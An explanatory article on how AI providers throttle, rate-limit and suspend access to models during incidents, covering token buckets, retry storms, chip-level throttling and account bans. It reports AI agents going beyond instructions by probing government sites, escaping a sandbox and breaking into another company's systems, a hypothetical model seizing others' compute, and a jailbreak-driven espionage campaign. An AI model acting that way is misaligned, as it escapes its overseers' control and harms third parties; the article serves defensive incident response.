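# Throttling and restricting access to AI systems during incidents

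## What an AI incident is and where access can be cut

When something goes wrong, a company that runs an AI model for other people can throttle it, which means capping how much people use the model or how fast it runs. The company can also restrict access by blocking some users, switching off some functions or withdrawing the model altogether. Security teams have long taken similar measures on ordinary computer systems, and they use them early, often before anyone knows what caused the problem.

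In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Its agents (AI systems that act through tools, such as a web browser, over many steps) had been searching US government websites and had gone beyond their instructions. Some of the facts were still unsettled, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. The company said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Although the pause affected training rather than customers' access, the order of events is typical in that the provider (the company that runs a model and serves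 it to others) acted before it had established all the facts.

### Incident and containment

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or is about to, through misuse, malfunction or unauthorised action. Official definitions differ on whether an event counts before it causes harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its definition in May 2024. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident requires actual harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm a hazard, according to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*.

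In computer security, an event can count as an incident before it causes harm. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts a statutory definition that covers anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" an information system. The OECD's definition suits people who compile statistics of harm, but the security definition is better for deciding whether to cut off a user, because it covers threats that can still be stopped before they cause harm.

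Some events fit no official category well. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident in which AI agents had filled a German wiki. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the incident did not fit cleanly into either category. OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*. A provider can restrict an agent without first settling whether it must report the incident.

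Containment limits harm while people are still finding and fixing the cause of an incident. Nelson and colleagues describe it as preventing the incident from expanding, and they treat it separately from analysis, eradication and recovery. Analysis establishes what happened and why. Eradication removes whatever let the incident happen, for instance by closing the vulnerability that an attacker used. Recovery restores normal service and confirms that it works. NIST's older *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012) puts containment ahead of the rest because it gives responders time to develop a suitable remedy.

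A case from July 2026 shows the difference between containment and repair. OpenAI contained the incident by pausing a pre-release model after it escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment) and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The repair came later, when OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to hold on to its instructions better, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*.

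Restoring service can be slow. After a separate incident that month, in which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped training for two weeks. When it announced new safeguards in August, smaller training runs were going ahead, but its largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) were still on hold, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported.

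AI systems add another reason not to wait for the cause, since investigators may never find a single one. An engineer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code, patch it, and replay the failure to check the patch. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* explains that this approach fails with AI because a model's outputs are probabilistic, so one clean test proves little. Bad behaviour can also come from the interaction of training data, later adjustments to the model, the documents it retrieves and the user's context. Harm mounts while the investigation continues. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous, and a gap in one can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first.

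Microsoft wants at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, whatever the cause turns out to be. Staff then widen the block to related variants over the first 24 hours. Fixing the problem at its source takes days or weeks.

### The path of a request

Suppose a small firm's program sends a hosted model a request to collect figures from a public website and post a summary. The request passes through an account, a gateway, a safety classifier, an inference engine and a set of tools, and the provider can cut access at each of these points.

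The request arrives under the firm's account with a credential, a key that lets the program in. At this point the provider can close the account or block the internet address the request comes from. It can also admit only customers on an approved list. But it cannot easily tell the firm's users apart. If the firm has built an app on the model and one user misuses it, closing the account cuts off every user of the app.

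The next place to cut access is the gateway, the server that checks the credential and passes the request on to a model. The gateway can count requests, so it is the natural place to cap them per minute or per hour (rate limiting). It can also send traffic to a fallback, such as an older and weaker model. Neither measure depends on what a request is about, so both are quick to apply, but they affect harmless requests along with harmful ones.

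The safety classifier looks at the content of requests. During an incident, the provider can set it to block inputs already known to be bad, or lower the estimated risk at which it refuses a request. A stricter setting stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones (false positives).

The inference engine is the software that runs the model and produces its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. The provider can slow the engine down, shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once), or reset long sessions so that the model loses track of earlier steps. The provider can also switch the engine off, which cuts off every user, including those with valid credentials.

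In the example, the model is working as an agent, so it produces text and also issues commands, such as one to fetch a page or post a summary. The provider can withdraw the browser, cap the number of commands or require a person's approval for each. The model can still answer questions without its tools. Often the tools run on the customer's computers. In that case the provider can stop the model from issuing more commands, but the customer controls what happens to those already sent.

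After that, the request takes effect in the outside world, and the provider's controls can no longer stop it. In one of the incidents that OpenAI was reviewing in September, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Pausing a model does not take down a post, but the site's owner can remove it, and whoever issued a stolen credential can cancel it. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations authorise their internet and cloud companies in advance to contain certain attacks automatically.

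Even a complete disconnection may not stop the damage. The 2012 NIST guide describes a compromised computer on which a malicious process regularly contacts another machine. When responders disconnect the computer from the network, the contact fails, and the process reacts by encrypting the hard drive.

Where a provider should cut access depends partly on how much it knows. Closing an account stops all of the customer's requests, most of which may be harmless. At the tools, the provider can inspect a specific command and refuse only that one, but it has very little time to do so and no later chance to stop the command.

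### Five kinds of restriction

In *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) were the first to fully set out the idea that AI companies should have such measures ready. They noted that some research on catastrophic risk had dealt with assessing models before release, but very little public work dealt with what to do once a model was in use. They took much of their list of measures from an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues and combined it with the cybersecurity routine of preparing, monitoring, acting and recovering. The table below shows the list's five categories, with a last column added to show where on the request's path each example takes effect.

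| What the provider limits | Example | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block people with a history of misuse | Account |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts in a given time | Gateway |
| Capabilities or features | Filter out answers that look like malware | Safety classifier |
| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, such as self-driving cars | Account, through the terms of use |
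| Everything (shutdown) | Withdraw the model from the market | Gateway or inference engine |

The categories are based on what the provider restricts, which does not always indicate where the restriction is applied. For example, a cap on the number of commands an agent may issue is a limit on frequency, but it is applied at the tools. Limits on use differ from the other categories because a ban on high-stakes applications is a rule that does not itself block access. To notice a breach, the provider has to know who its customers are and what they are building.

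O'Brien and colleagues meant companies to combine these measures, as in one of their hypothetical scenarios. During the night, a model starts giving irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests. When complaints pass a preset limit, the system automatically cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. Those customers still get bad answers, which the security staff study. By 5 a.m. the staff conclude that someone has broken in, but they don't know who. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down. Tests later show that the model itself was taking over other users' requests to get more computing power. The partial restriction did not stop this behaviour, but it protected most customers from it and gave the staff answers to examine.

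AI shutdowns before 2023 were easier. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had had time to build on either, and they worried that companies would grow less willing to pull a model once many businesses depended on it. *Frontier model offline by official order* (Chizhik, 2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 on a US government directive, so the suspension is little evidence of whether companies would pull such a model voluntarily.

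### When someone else holds the weights

All these measures depend on requests passing through the provider. Anyone with enough computing power and a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model on their own inference engine, even if the provider closes every account. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to models that people reach through a provider's interface, and call the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models.

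A provider can lose control of a model by publishing its weights for download or by having them stolen. It cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and it has no way to make a thief apply restrictions. Sharing the weights with a business partner is more manageable, because a contract can require the partner to apply any restriction the provider decides on.

Cloud companies may still be able to act. Most large AI deployments run in their data centres, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help to find a harmful deployment and shut it down. This would stop some copies of an open or stolen model, but investigators would first have to trace the harm to a particular rented machine. Cloud companies could not shut down a copy running on its owner's hardware.

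An agent's escape from a test environment differs from the loss of weights, although news reports can make the two sound alike. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July incident was an escape in which the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and entered another company's systems. As long as the weights exist only on the provider's machines, the provider can still end the agent's activity by stopping the inference engine there, wherever the agent's actions have taken effect. This would no longer work if an agent copied its own weights to an outside computer. O'Brien and colleagues considered this hypothetical in 2023 but still listed it among the ways of losing control.

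### Speed, harm averted and side effects

Responders can judge every measure by how fast it takes effect, how much harm it averts, and who else it affects. These criteria are similar to some in the 2012 NIST guide, which tells responders to consider how long a containment strategy takes, whether it contains the incident fully or partly, and how it affects the availability of services. The guide also lists other criteria, such as the need to preserve evidence.

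How fast a response needs to be depends on how quickly the harm happens. Microsoft's 60 minutes would be a good result against a user who is assembling something dangerous over several days, but it would have been too slow for Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. O'Brien and colleagues use the Knight Capital example to argue for automatic responses.

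How much harm a measure prevents depends on its timing and on whether the harm grows with the volume of use. A cap on requests slows a disinformation campaign that needs a steady flow of text, but it does almost nothing to stop someone who needs one correct answer about a pathogen. For that case, O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering outputs. If the user has already received and shared the answer, disabling the account prevents no harm in that incident, though tighter access for everyone may prevent the next one.

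The people affected by mistake are mostly downstream customers, the businesses and individuals whose products or work depend on the model. A shutdown can break their software, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. In one of their scenarios, the provider therefore exempts emergency services and energy companies from an hourly cap. In another, it considers but rejects a similar exemption because attackers could break into the exempt accounts and keep using the model.

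## Limiting how much a model can be used

A provider that caps use also needs a rule for which requests to let through. A limit of 360 requests an hour doesn't settle whether a customer can send all 360 in the first minute, or send nothing for half an hour and then try to catch up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses an algorithm called the token bucket, according to its customer page *Rate limits*. These "tokens" are unrelated to the text tokens that a model reads and writes, so it is clearer to call them permits.

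### The token bucket

The gateway keeps a running count for each customer, which works like a bucket of permits:

1. The bucket starts full. It can hold B permits and no more.
2. New permits drop in at a steady rate, r. Any that arrive while the bucket is full spill over and disappear.
3. Each request costs one permit. If the bucket contains one, the gateway removes it and passes the request to the model.
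4. If the bucket is empty, the gateway rejects the request or holds it until the next permit arrives.

This limits how many requests a customer can make. In a period of length t, a customer can use the permits in the bucket at the start (at most B) and those that arrive during the period (at most rt), so at most B + rt requests pass. If the bucket holds 20 permits and gains one every 10 seconds, a customer can make 20 requests at once and another 360 over the following hour, for a total of 380. Over a day the limit is 8,660, so the initial 20 make little difference.

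The method comes from computer networks, where it limits how much data a sender can transmit. *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, describes a stream of data by the same two numbers. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter in Peter Dordal's textbook on computer networks, proves the ceiling and works through small cases. In one, the bucket holds four permits and gains one every three milliseconds. A sender that transmits one packet every millisecond gets five packets through. When the sixth arrives, the bucket contains only two thirds of a permit, so the packet exceeds the limit.

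During an incident, r determines how much gets through in the long run and B determines how much in a burst. A provider can also apply two buckets to each customer at once. The textbook suggests a small one to limit the peak rate and a larger one to limit the average.

Starting with a full bucket is a weakness in an emergency. Suppose a provider with 50,000 customers imposes the cap of 20 permits plus one every 10 seconds. If every bucket starts full, the model may answer a million requests before the cap slows anyone down. The provider can avoid this by starting the buckets empty, but this blocks everyone for the first 10 seconds.

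A simpler method is to count requests and reset the count every hour. But then a customer with a limit of 360 can send 360 just before the reset and 360 just after, so 720 pass within a couple of minutes. Anthropic instead refills its limits continuously, and warns customers that a limit of 60 requests per minute may be enforced as one request per second.

The cap applies to each bucket separately. Ten customers with one bucket each can together send ten times as much as one customer, and so can one person who spreads use over ten accounts.

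### What to count

A cap on requests counts a one-line question the same as an order for a 50-page report, so Anthropic sets three limits per minute on each model: one on requests, one on the text tokens a customer sends and one on the text tokens the model writes. At the lowest of its standard tiers, a customer using Claude Fable 5.2 can make 4,000 requests, send 500,000 tokens and receive 100,000 tokens each minute. If a typical answer is 1,000 tokens long, the customer reaches the limit on tokens received after 100 answers, before reaching the limit of 4,000 requests.

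Anthropic says its limits are meant to reduce misuse as well as manage capacity, and new customers may start with lower limits than the standard ones as a precaution against fraud. But a limit of 100 answers a minute still allows 6,000 an hour, so a provider would have to set limits far below its usual ones to contain an incident.

Caps on tokens also have gaps. Anthropic's input limit excludes cached text, which the system has already processed and stored for reuse. A customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can therefore send 10 million a minute if 80% of them are cached. The exemption makes commercial sense because cached text costs a fraction of the normal price, but it makes the limit a poor measure of total input. The output limit doesn't have this gap, because the gateway counts tokens as the model produces them.

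Anthropic also limits how fast a customer's use can grow. In any minute, a customer can exceed its own recent peak by no more than a set amount. This would slow a thief who stole a credential from a business that normally sends little, because the thief could not jump straight to the full limit. However, these growth limits do not apply to requests submitted in batches for later processing, and a customer on the lowest standard tier can have 200,000 of those queued. A provider that caps new requests during an incident therefore also has to decide what to do with the work it has already accepted.

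For agents, it makes more sense to count how many are running. Anthropic limits customers of its agent service to 300 requests a minute for operations such as creating agents and sessions, which restricts how fast sessions start. A cap on simultaneous sessions instead restricts how much work goes on at once. A customer allowed ten at a time could run 120 five-minute sessions in an hour. The same customer could run ten agents all day, which would do 240 hours of work between them. Starting them takes only ten requests, so a cap on those requests would barely affect this customer. Neither cap controls what an agent does in an hour, which depends on its speed and tools.

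O'Brien and colleagues list two broader caps, on the number of people who can use a model and on the number of applications developers can build on it. These caps limit how widely a problem can spread, but one heavy user can still do as much as before.

A cap on prompts can make some long tasks impossible, at least for a user with one account, because those tasks take many steps. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, users build agents on a company's model, but the agents use up their prompts several minutes into each hour and then stop. The company raises the cap in response to feedback, and the agents become practical. Before long, one group is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for several months while it identifies those responsible.

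### Bing's five-turn limit

A cap on conversation length is meant to end conversations before they get long enough for the model to start misbehaving. Microsoft used one for this purpose in February 2023. Such a cap does not necessarily reduce total use.

A week after opening a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers that did not fit "our designed tone". Microsoft explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes adopted the tone of the person it was talking to.

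Soon afterwards, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the model lost the earlier conversation.

The session cap mattered more than the daily one. A user could still ask 50 questions a day, but only in ten separate conversations, each far shorter than 15 questions. The cap was also good containment because Microsoft did not need to find out which of its explanations was right, since both problems took a long conversation to develop.

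The limit also had little effect on most users. Microsoft said that the vast majority found what they wanted within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users who liked long chats were less happy. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that there was a backlash on social media and that Microsoft raised the caps to six turns per session and 60 per day, saying it intended to bring longer chats back. Microsoft later raised them to 10 and 120, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*.

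By the end of March, Bing Chat's caps had reached 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). The session cap alone therefore no longer kept users below the 15 questions at which the trouble had begun. Microsoft had meanwhile said that it was improving the model, but its April document *The new Bing* (2023) still gave the turn limit as the company's remedy for "conversational drift" and said the company was evaluating others.

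### Harm that grows with volume

Most throttling limits harm by reducing the number of outputs, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much harm this can prevent. If a model produces 10,000 harmful outputs an hour and the provider needs 48 hours to fix the cause, doing nothing in the meantime results in 480,000 harmful outputs.

Now suppose that after two hours the provider throttles the model so that it produces only 500 harmful outputs an hour. The first two hours account for 20,000 and the other 46 for 23,000, for a total of 43,000. If the provider acts six hours later, the total is 100,000.

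In general, suppose the model produces h₀ harmful outputs per hour before the throttle and h₁ per hour after it. If the provider applies the throttle after a hours and finishes the repair after T hours, the total is h₀a + h₁(T − a). Each hour of delay in applying the throttle adds h₀ − h₁ harmful outputs, or 9,500 in the example. The table compares a few courses of action.

| What the provider does | Harmful outputs over 48 hours |
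|---|---|
| Nothing until the repair | 480,000 |
| Throttles after 8 hours | 100,000 |
| Stops all output after 8 hours | 80,000 |
| Throttles after 2 hours | 43,000 |
| Throttles after 2 hours, stops all output after 8 | 23,000 |

An early throttle allows less total harm than a late shutdown, even though some harm continues for two days. The total harm is equal if the shutdown happens after 4.3 hours. So if managers need more than about two extra hours to agree on a shutdown, the provider should throttle the model while they discuss it.

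The throttle also reduces the pressure on engineers to work quickly. Without it, finishing the repair in 24 hours instead of 48 prevents 240,000 harmful outputs. If the throttle is in place after two hours, finishing early prevents only 12,000, which may not be worth the risk of a rushed repair.

All of this assumes that a cap reduces harmful outputs in proportion to total use, which is reasonable for a malfunction but often wrong for deliberate misuse. Suppose a customer makes 1,000 requests an hour, 50 of which lead to harmful outputs, and the provider caps the customer at 100. If a fault makes 5% of answers harmful at random, the number of harmful outputs falls from 50 to 5. But if the customer is making harmful requests on purpose, it can still send all 50 and drop only harmless ones. The cap then reduces harm only if it is set below 50, a number the provider probably does not know. An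 innocent customer of the same size would lose 90% of its service under the cap of 100.

The calculation also treats every output as equally harmful, which is wrong for information that does its damage the first time someone obtains it.

### When one answer is enough

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and some jailbreaks work only occasionally. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

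Even if each attempt is unlikely to work, the chance that at least one succeeds approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows. Suppose an attempt works once in 1,000 times, and a rate limit allows 20 attempts immediately and one more every 10 seconds. In an hour, an attacker can make 380 attempts and has a 32% chance of success. In a day, the attacker can make 8,660 attempts, and the chance rises to 99.98%.

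A tighter cap delays this result but can't prevent it, because a patient attacker will eventually succeed under any cap above zero. The attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of success, which takes a little under two hours. If the bucket refills ten times more slowly, the same number takes almost 19 hours.

The time is useful if someone uses it to stop the attacker. Suppose reviewers need six hours to notice the attempts and close the account. Under the original cap, the attacker can make 2,180 attempts in that time and has an 89% chance of success. If the provider allows only 20 attempts in the six hours, the chance falls to 2%.

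But caps this tight would keep most customers from doing any ordinary work. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 1% throughout a 48-hour repair, the provider could allow each customer only 10 requests in those two days. Making the jailbreak ten times less likely to succeed would give the provider about as much time as making the cap ten times tighter, without restricting every customer, although a stricter safety classifier would wrongly flag some harmless requests.

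Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns from failures, because that attacker's chance of success rises over time. Someone who keeps sending nearly the same prompt may fail every time for the same reason, so the extra attempts add less risk than the formula predicts. Providers also rarely know p during an incident. The formula is most useful for identifying cases where a cap is not enough, such as when one success would be a disaster and attempts are easy to make.

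### Retry storms

A tight cap rejects most requests, and software often resends rejected requests. If a gateway admits one request in 20 and every program retries each rejected request up to three times, nearly four times the usual traffic arrives. Engineers call this a retry storm, and it can continue until the whole system fails, according to *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022), guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

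A retry storm does not add harmful outputs as long as the gateway enforces the cap, because the model still answers only the permitted number of requests. But the retries could overload the gateway itself. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*, a chapter by Google engineers, notes that a server can become overloaded even when it spends most of its processing power rejecting requests.

Retries multiply when services depend on one another. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives the example of a chain of five services, the last of which calls a database. If the database starts to fail and each service tries three times, the database receives 243 (3⁵) times its normal load. In an AI product, a user's app may call an agent, which calls a software library, which calls the provider's gateway. If the app, agent and library each try three times, one request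 becomes 27. Amazon usually lets only one layer retry.

The standard remedy is exponential backoff, in which programs wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, up to some maximum. But programs that fail together also retry together. If a gateway rejects 10,000 programs in the same second and each waits exactly one second, all 10,000 return at once. Brooker (2015), in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, proposed adding a random delay, known as jitter. If the programs choose their waiting times at random from a ten-second range, about 1,000 return each second. Most of Amazon's software libraries for cloud customers now support this.

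When players overwhelmed the servers of the game Pokémon GO, their apps began to retry in step, producing huge spikes in traffic. Google, which carried the traffic, protected the servers by capping how much it would accept for the game. This gave the developer, Niantic, enough relief to restore normal service and add capacity. Niantic then gave the apps backoff and jitter (longer, randomised waits between retries), according to High Scalability's *Case study Pokémon GO on Google Cloud Load Balancing*. This made another surge of synchronised retries less likely.

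Waiting does not reduce the total amount of work, however. Brooker argues in *What is Backoff For?* (2022) that backoff helps with short spikes but may do nothing for a long overload, depending on who is sending the requests. A program that works through a list and waits for each answer before sending the next request slows down when it backs off, so the load falls. But if a million people each open a website once a day, none of them knows that the others have had to wait, so new requests keep arriving at the same rate. In Brooker's simulations, backoff had almost no effect on the extra traffic from retries when there were very many independent clients, but it worked well with a limited number of clients that each sent one request at a time.

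A two-day AI throttle is a long overload by this definition. Backoff will reduce requests from a customer's overnight data-processing job, but it will do little about requests from the public using a chatbot. The provider has to reduce those another way, for instance by telling people that the service is limited, or send the requests to a fallback. The fallback also needs a cap. Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* warns that throttling only at the gateway can protect one component while shifting the overload to others.

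Engineers can also limit retries directly. Amazon limits each program's retries with a token bucket, which lets the program retry freely for a short time and then only at a fixed rate. Goh (2018), in slides for a reliability engineering conference, suggested that retries should make up no more than 10% of the requests a program sends. Under that rule, rejections can raise traffic by only about 11%, compared with the near fourfold increase in the earlier example. Google's engineers go further and have each program track the share of its requests that were rejected in the previous two minutes. When that share is high, the program starts to drop requests itself, before they reach the network.

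The provider can help by stating clearly what a rejection means. Many of Anthropic's rejections include how many seconds to wait before retrying. When a customer has reached its monthly spending cap, the rejection gives no waiting time, and automatic retries fail until access resumes. Software that does not distinguish these cases will keep resending requests that cannot succeed. The same could happen in an incident if a provider suspended an account but sent its usual message for when the service is busy.

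All these remedies rely on well-behaved clients. An attacker can ignore the waiting time and resend constantly. If all customers share one bucket, the attacker's program will take permits that would have gone to programs that waited, which is a good reason to give each customer a separate bucket.

Retries can also duplicate actions. Amazon Builders' Library notes that a request may have taken effect even though the sender never received a reply. If software then repeats the request, the action happens twice unless the receiving system can recognise the duplicate. A throttled agent could make the same payment or send the same message twice.

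### Throttling inside the chip

Caps at a gateway are software, and an agent with broad access to a provider's systems might be able to change them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) proposes slowing models down in the chip itself, with circuits that no software can reach. Governments already restrict which chips some buyers can have, and other researchers have proposed switches that turn a chip off. The Princeton proposal falls between these approaches, with a chip that runs at full speed until a signal slows it down.

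A chip that runs AI models spends much of its time moving data between its memory and the cores that do the calculations. The cores share a store of recently used data, called the L2 cache, and each core also has its own small, fast memory. In a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, a chip common in data centres, the researchers tested ways of restricting this traffic and selected four. The table shows how much performance fell when they cut each resource to an eighth of its normal level or, for delay, increased it eightfold. It also gives the number of extra flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

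| Mechanism | Loss of speed reading a prompt | Loss of speed writing an answer | Extra flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close off most of the L2 cache to new data | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Delay each request to the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Limit how often the L2 cache can reply | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Let each core use fewer sections of its own memory at once | 63% | 17% | None |

The limit on replies is a tiny token bucket, with permits measured out in clock cycles. Each mechanism needs little new circuitry because the researchers adapted designs that chipmakers already use for other purposes.

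The two middle columns differ because reading and writing put different demands on the chip. A model reads a prompt many text tokens at a time. The cores reuse the same data, so performance suffers if there is no room to keep it nearby, but a delay in fetching data does little harm because the cores have other calculations to do while they wait. The model writes one token at a time and does little calculation on each piece of data it fetches, so the cores sit idle while they wait and every delay slows the answer. An operator who only lengthened the delay would make the model write five times more slowly but leave it reading documents at almost full speed.

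The chip can change its setting in a single clock cycle, and performance then takes about 5,000 to 80,000 cycles to settle. At the chip's clock speed, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds (the paper gives 50 milliseconds, which does not match its own figures), so the circuits would add almost no time to an incident response. Somebody still has to notice the problem and send the signal. Ma and colleagues leave detection to others, but they suggest that a trusted authority could send a signal that the chip checks cryptographically, or that the chip could one day detect bad behaviour itself.

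An 80% cut is also fairly mild compared with software caps. In the earlier example, it would reduce 10,000 harmful outputs an hour to 2,000. If the provider applied it after two hours, the total by the time of the repair would be 112,000, compared with 43,000 for the software throttle. Like any limit on speed, it would only delay an attacker who needs one success. The team argues that it would still work if a model or an intruder had taken control of the software. They assume that neither can alter the chip, even if a human attacker has physical access to it.

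The throttled chip would still be useful for other work. The researchers ran six other kinds of program on the simulated chip, including graphics and scientific computing, which generally slowed far less than the AI model. One scientific program was an exception, because it also depended on the cores' own memory. Switching off cores, the more obvious approach, slowed nearly everything.

All the performance loss figures come from simulation. The researchers used a real A100 to measure how heavily AI calculations load its parts, but nobody has built a chip with the four mechanisms. To estimate the speed of three complete models, including Meta's Llama 3, they added up the simulated times of each model's main calculations, leaving out smaller operations and the gaps between steps. They expect newer chips to behave similarly but say the exact numbers may change.

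The researchers also measured only speed. No agent attempted a harmful task on the slowed chip, so we cannot tell from the results how much less dangerous it would have been. No one tried to get around the throttle either. The researchers argue that rewriting the model's software would recover little speed, because the code they used already adapts well to limited resources. That is plausible for a single chip, but an operator or agent with access to five chips could make up for an 80% slowdown on each by using them all.

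Chips already in data centres do not have these circuits, so a provider would have to buy new chips to use the method. Existing chips can lower their clock speed, normally to save power. In the same simulation, slowing the clock of the network that connects the cores to the cache cut reading speed by 87% and writing speed by 59%. The researchers set this option aside because it is less selective about which programs it slows.

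## Restricting who can use a model

A throttle slows legitimate users as well as attackers. If a provider can tell who is causing the harm, it can cut off those users and leave the others alone. The narrowest restriction is suspending one account. A provider can also block a whole group or region, admit only users on an approved list, or withdraw the model from everyone. How narrowly it can restrict access depends on what it knows about its users.

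### Suspending an account

To suspend an account, a provider needs to know that harmful requests came from it, but not who sent them. Once the gateway stops accepting the account's credentials, the next request fails.

Providers routinely restrict who can use their models. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. That was more than twice the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) reported for the first half of the year. The bans cover all kinds of rule-breaking, not just serious incidents.

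Some of these bans were mistakes. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 bans. The true number of mistakes could be much higher, because there was only about one appeal for every 28 bans, and someone who loses a free account may not bother to appeal.

During an incident, a temporary suspension often makes more sense than a ban, because the provider is still working out what happened. OpenAI uses temporary suspensions for its models with the strongest hacking abilities. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, it may suspend access when suspicious activity passes a threshold, and then review the activity. OpenAI warns that these suspensions will sometimes affect legitimate security researchers. Customers who think they were suspended by mistake can ask for access back before the seven-day period ends.

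### Bans during the 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had got past the model's safeguards and was attacking about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests per second, and people stepped in mainly for important decisions.

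Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Banning accounts one at a time can alert attackers while some of their other accounts still work. If the provider waits until it has found every account, it may learn more, but the attack continues. Waiting was harmful in this case because the agents worked quickly. In Anthropic's examples, the AI took one to four hours to get from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems, and two to six hours to copy and sort the contents of a database. With one more day of access, an attacker could do both at least twice.

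Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It did not say how many accounts it banned or whether any of the intrusions happened during the ten days, so we cannot tell how much harm the bans prevented. The bans also could not undo earlier intrusions. Anthropic found evidence that the hackers had given other teams access to victims' systems, and those teams could continue without Claude. Only the victims could shut them out, so it was important to notify the victims as well as ban the accounts.

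### Users behind another company's product

Suspending one person is harder when they use the model through another company's app, because the provider may see only the app's account. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that providers would need those companies to share data about their users.

OpenAI uses a safety identifier, a code that an app attaches to each request to show which user it came from. OpenAI's *Safety checks* advises developers to create the code by scrambling the user's email address or internal user ID. OpenAI then receives the same code every time that person uses the app, but no personal information.

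Suppose an app has 10,000 users, one of whom repeatedly asks for help with a cyberattack. If the app sends OpenAI an identifier for each user, OpenAI can suspend just that user, after a human review and warnings. Otherwise, OpenAI may suspend the app's whole organisation, and the other 9,999 users would lose access to the model too.

OpenAI can also respond in smaller steps. It may hold back a suspicious user's answers while it runs more checks, which delays innocent users only briefly. When an organisation repeatedly makes high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI first sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. This gives a careless organisation time to find the user responsible, but it would be far too slow to contain an attack like the one in 2025.

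Blocking an individual is harsher. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier completely. It says it cannot currently unblock identifiers, so a mistaken block would be hard to correct.

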